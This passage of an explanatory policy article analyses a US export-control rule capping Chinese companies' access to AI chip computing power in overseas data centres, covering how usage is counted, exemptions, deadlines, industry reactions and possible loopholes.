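A data centre operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a large customer among linked sites. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also applies to "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. If two linked sites each provide 500 H100s (7.9 million TPP) to Chinese customers, their total of 15.8 million TPP is over the limit.

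Cloud companies often connect their sites in this way so that one can take over when another fails. Morrison Foerster advises them to consider setting aside separate computing power for customers from arms-embargoed countries. That could make the accounting easier, but operators would lose some of the benefit of sharing chips among all customers.

How to treat several customers in one data centre is less clear. BIS's background to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" from these countries and in another to computing power for "companies". Three unrelated Chinese tenants with 300 H100s each would be far below the limit individually, but together they would have 14.2 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's description suggests adding them up. That is also the more sensible reading, because otherwise a customer could multiply its limit by setting up new companies.

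The control also covers the weaker chips in 3A090.b, which the quotas did not cover. Operators cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts. According to Morrison Foerster, American chips remain under the control even after a foreign manufacturer builds them into its own servers.

A later change of use can also require a licence. An operator might have bought its chips before 2025, when it needed no licence, and used them only for local customers. If it starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, it needs a licence. This applies even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

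BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media user sees next. It did not consider these a comparable threat to national security. The exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which runs TikTok but also develops large language models. If all of the 628 megawatts ByteDance was expected to lease in Malaysia powered H100 servers, their computing power would be about 650 times the limit.

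The same H100 can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day. An operator that rents out whole servers often can't see which programs its customers run, so it may have to trust their descriptions. BIS requires "robust due diligence" on customers and their owners, but ownership is easier to document than the purpose of a program.

### Shared and part-time use

When a customer reserves whole servers all day, the operator can measure access simply by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's TPP. But many customers use chips for only part of the day or share them with others. Because TPP is a speed, the total in these cases can vary greatly depending on how it is calculated.

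| Use by Chinese companies | Total if every chip they use counts in full | Total by average use |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s all day | 11.1 million TPP | 11.1 million TPP |
| 1,500 H100s for 12 hours a day | 23.7 million TPP | 11.9 million TPP |
| 5 percent of the work on 10,000 shared H100s | 158.2 million TPP | 7.9 million TPP |

Average use is a better guide to training compute, but it depends on the period measured. A customer could rent 9,000 H100s for one month and still average less than 12 million TPP over the year.

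Counting every chip in full avoids that problem but gives absurd results for shared services. A chatbot company may process many users' requests on the same chip and send each request to whichever chip is free, so a few Chinese business customers could eventually use all of the company's chips, and every chip would count. BIS refers to "direct or indirect access", so operators also have to consider whether selling answers from a model counts as providing computing power. As of 2025, BIS had placed no new restrictions on using models over the internet.

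A cautious operator could confine all its Chinese customers to 94 H100 servers reserved for them. This would keep it under the limit by either method, and an inspector could check by counting the servers. However, chips would sit idle whenever those customers had little work to run.

### Deadlines and objections

Data centres that were already over the limit when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". These could limit their supply of new chips, which is a serious penalty for a growing cloud company but a milder one for a company that already has all the chips it wants. Shipments in transit on 19 November can be completed by 21 December under certain conditions.

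The public can comment until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the licence deadline. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies' comments. It also calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". Operators who relied on the old advisory opinions have good reason to object if BIS now treats those rentals as violations.

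AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Banks had put related loans on hold, and Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. But the licence requirement for five countries took effect on the same day, so the 12 million TPP limit can't explain all of these effects. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

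One can also argue that the limit is too loose, because it applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,500. No operator would exceed the limit, and each might be unaware of the other nine. Spreading the chips like this would work poorly for training one large model, but much better for running finished models or for much of the work in reinforcement learning.

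SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt in a similar way, by training at home and running models abroad. The January rule could help them train at home, since it allows H200s into China. Even one data centre at the limit could run a large model at a useful scale. If the model has 450 billion active parameters, as in the earlier example, 758 H100s could produce at most about 333,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 6,700 copies working at once.

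Better algorithms will weaken the limit on training as well. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, as assumed earlier, then in January 2027 a Chinese developer with the latest methods could match a January 2025 model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations by using a data centre at the limit for 108 days.

Front companies are another weakness. CNAS says Huawei probably used a company called Sophgo to get nearly three million chips from TSMC before researchers discovered the connection in late 2024. A cloud operator would find a front company even harder to detect, because it may know only the customer's name and payment account.

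The control may also not cover data centres inside the United States. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering any data centre, anywhere, and BIS uses the phrase "wherever located". But the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia that have never left the United States, none of these seems to have happened. BIS may worry less about such chips because American authorities can inspect them directly.

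A much lower limit would affect many ordinary customers, such as a Chinese manufacturer that rents a few dozen servers for its regional offices. BIS could instead keep the limit at 12 million TPP and add up each customer's use across all operators. It would then need regular reports from cloud companies around the world on who rents their chips.
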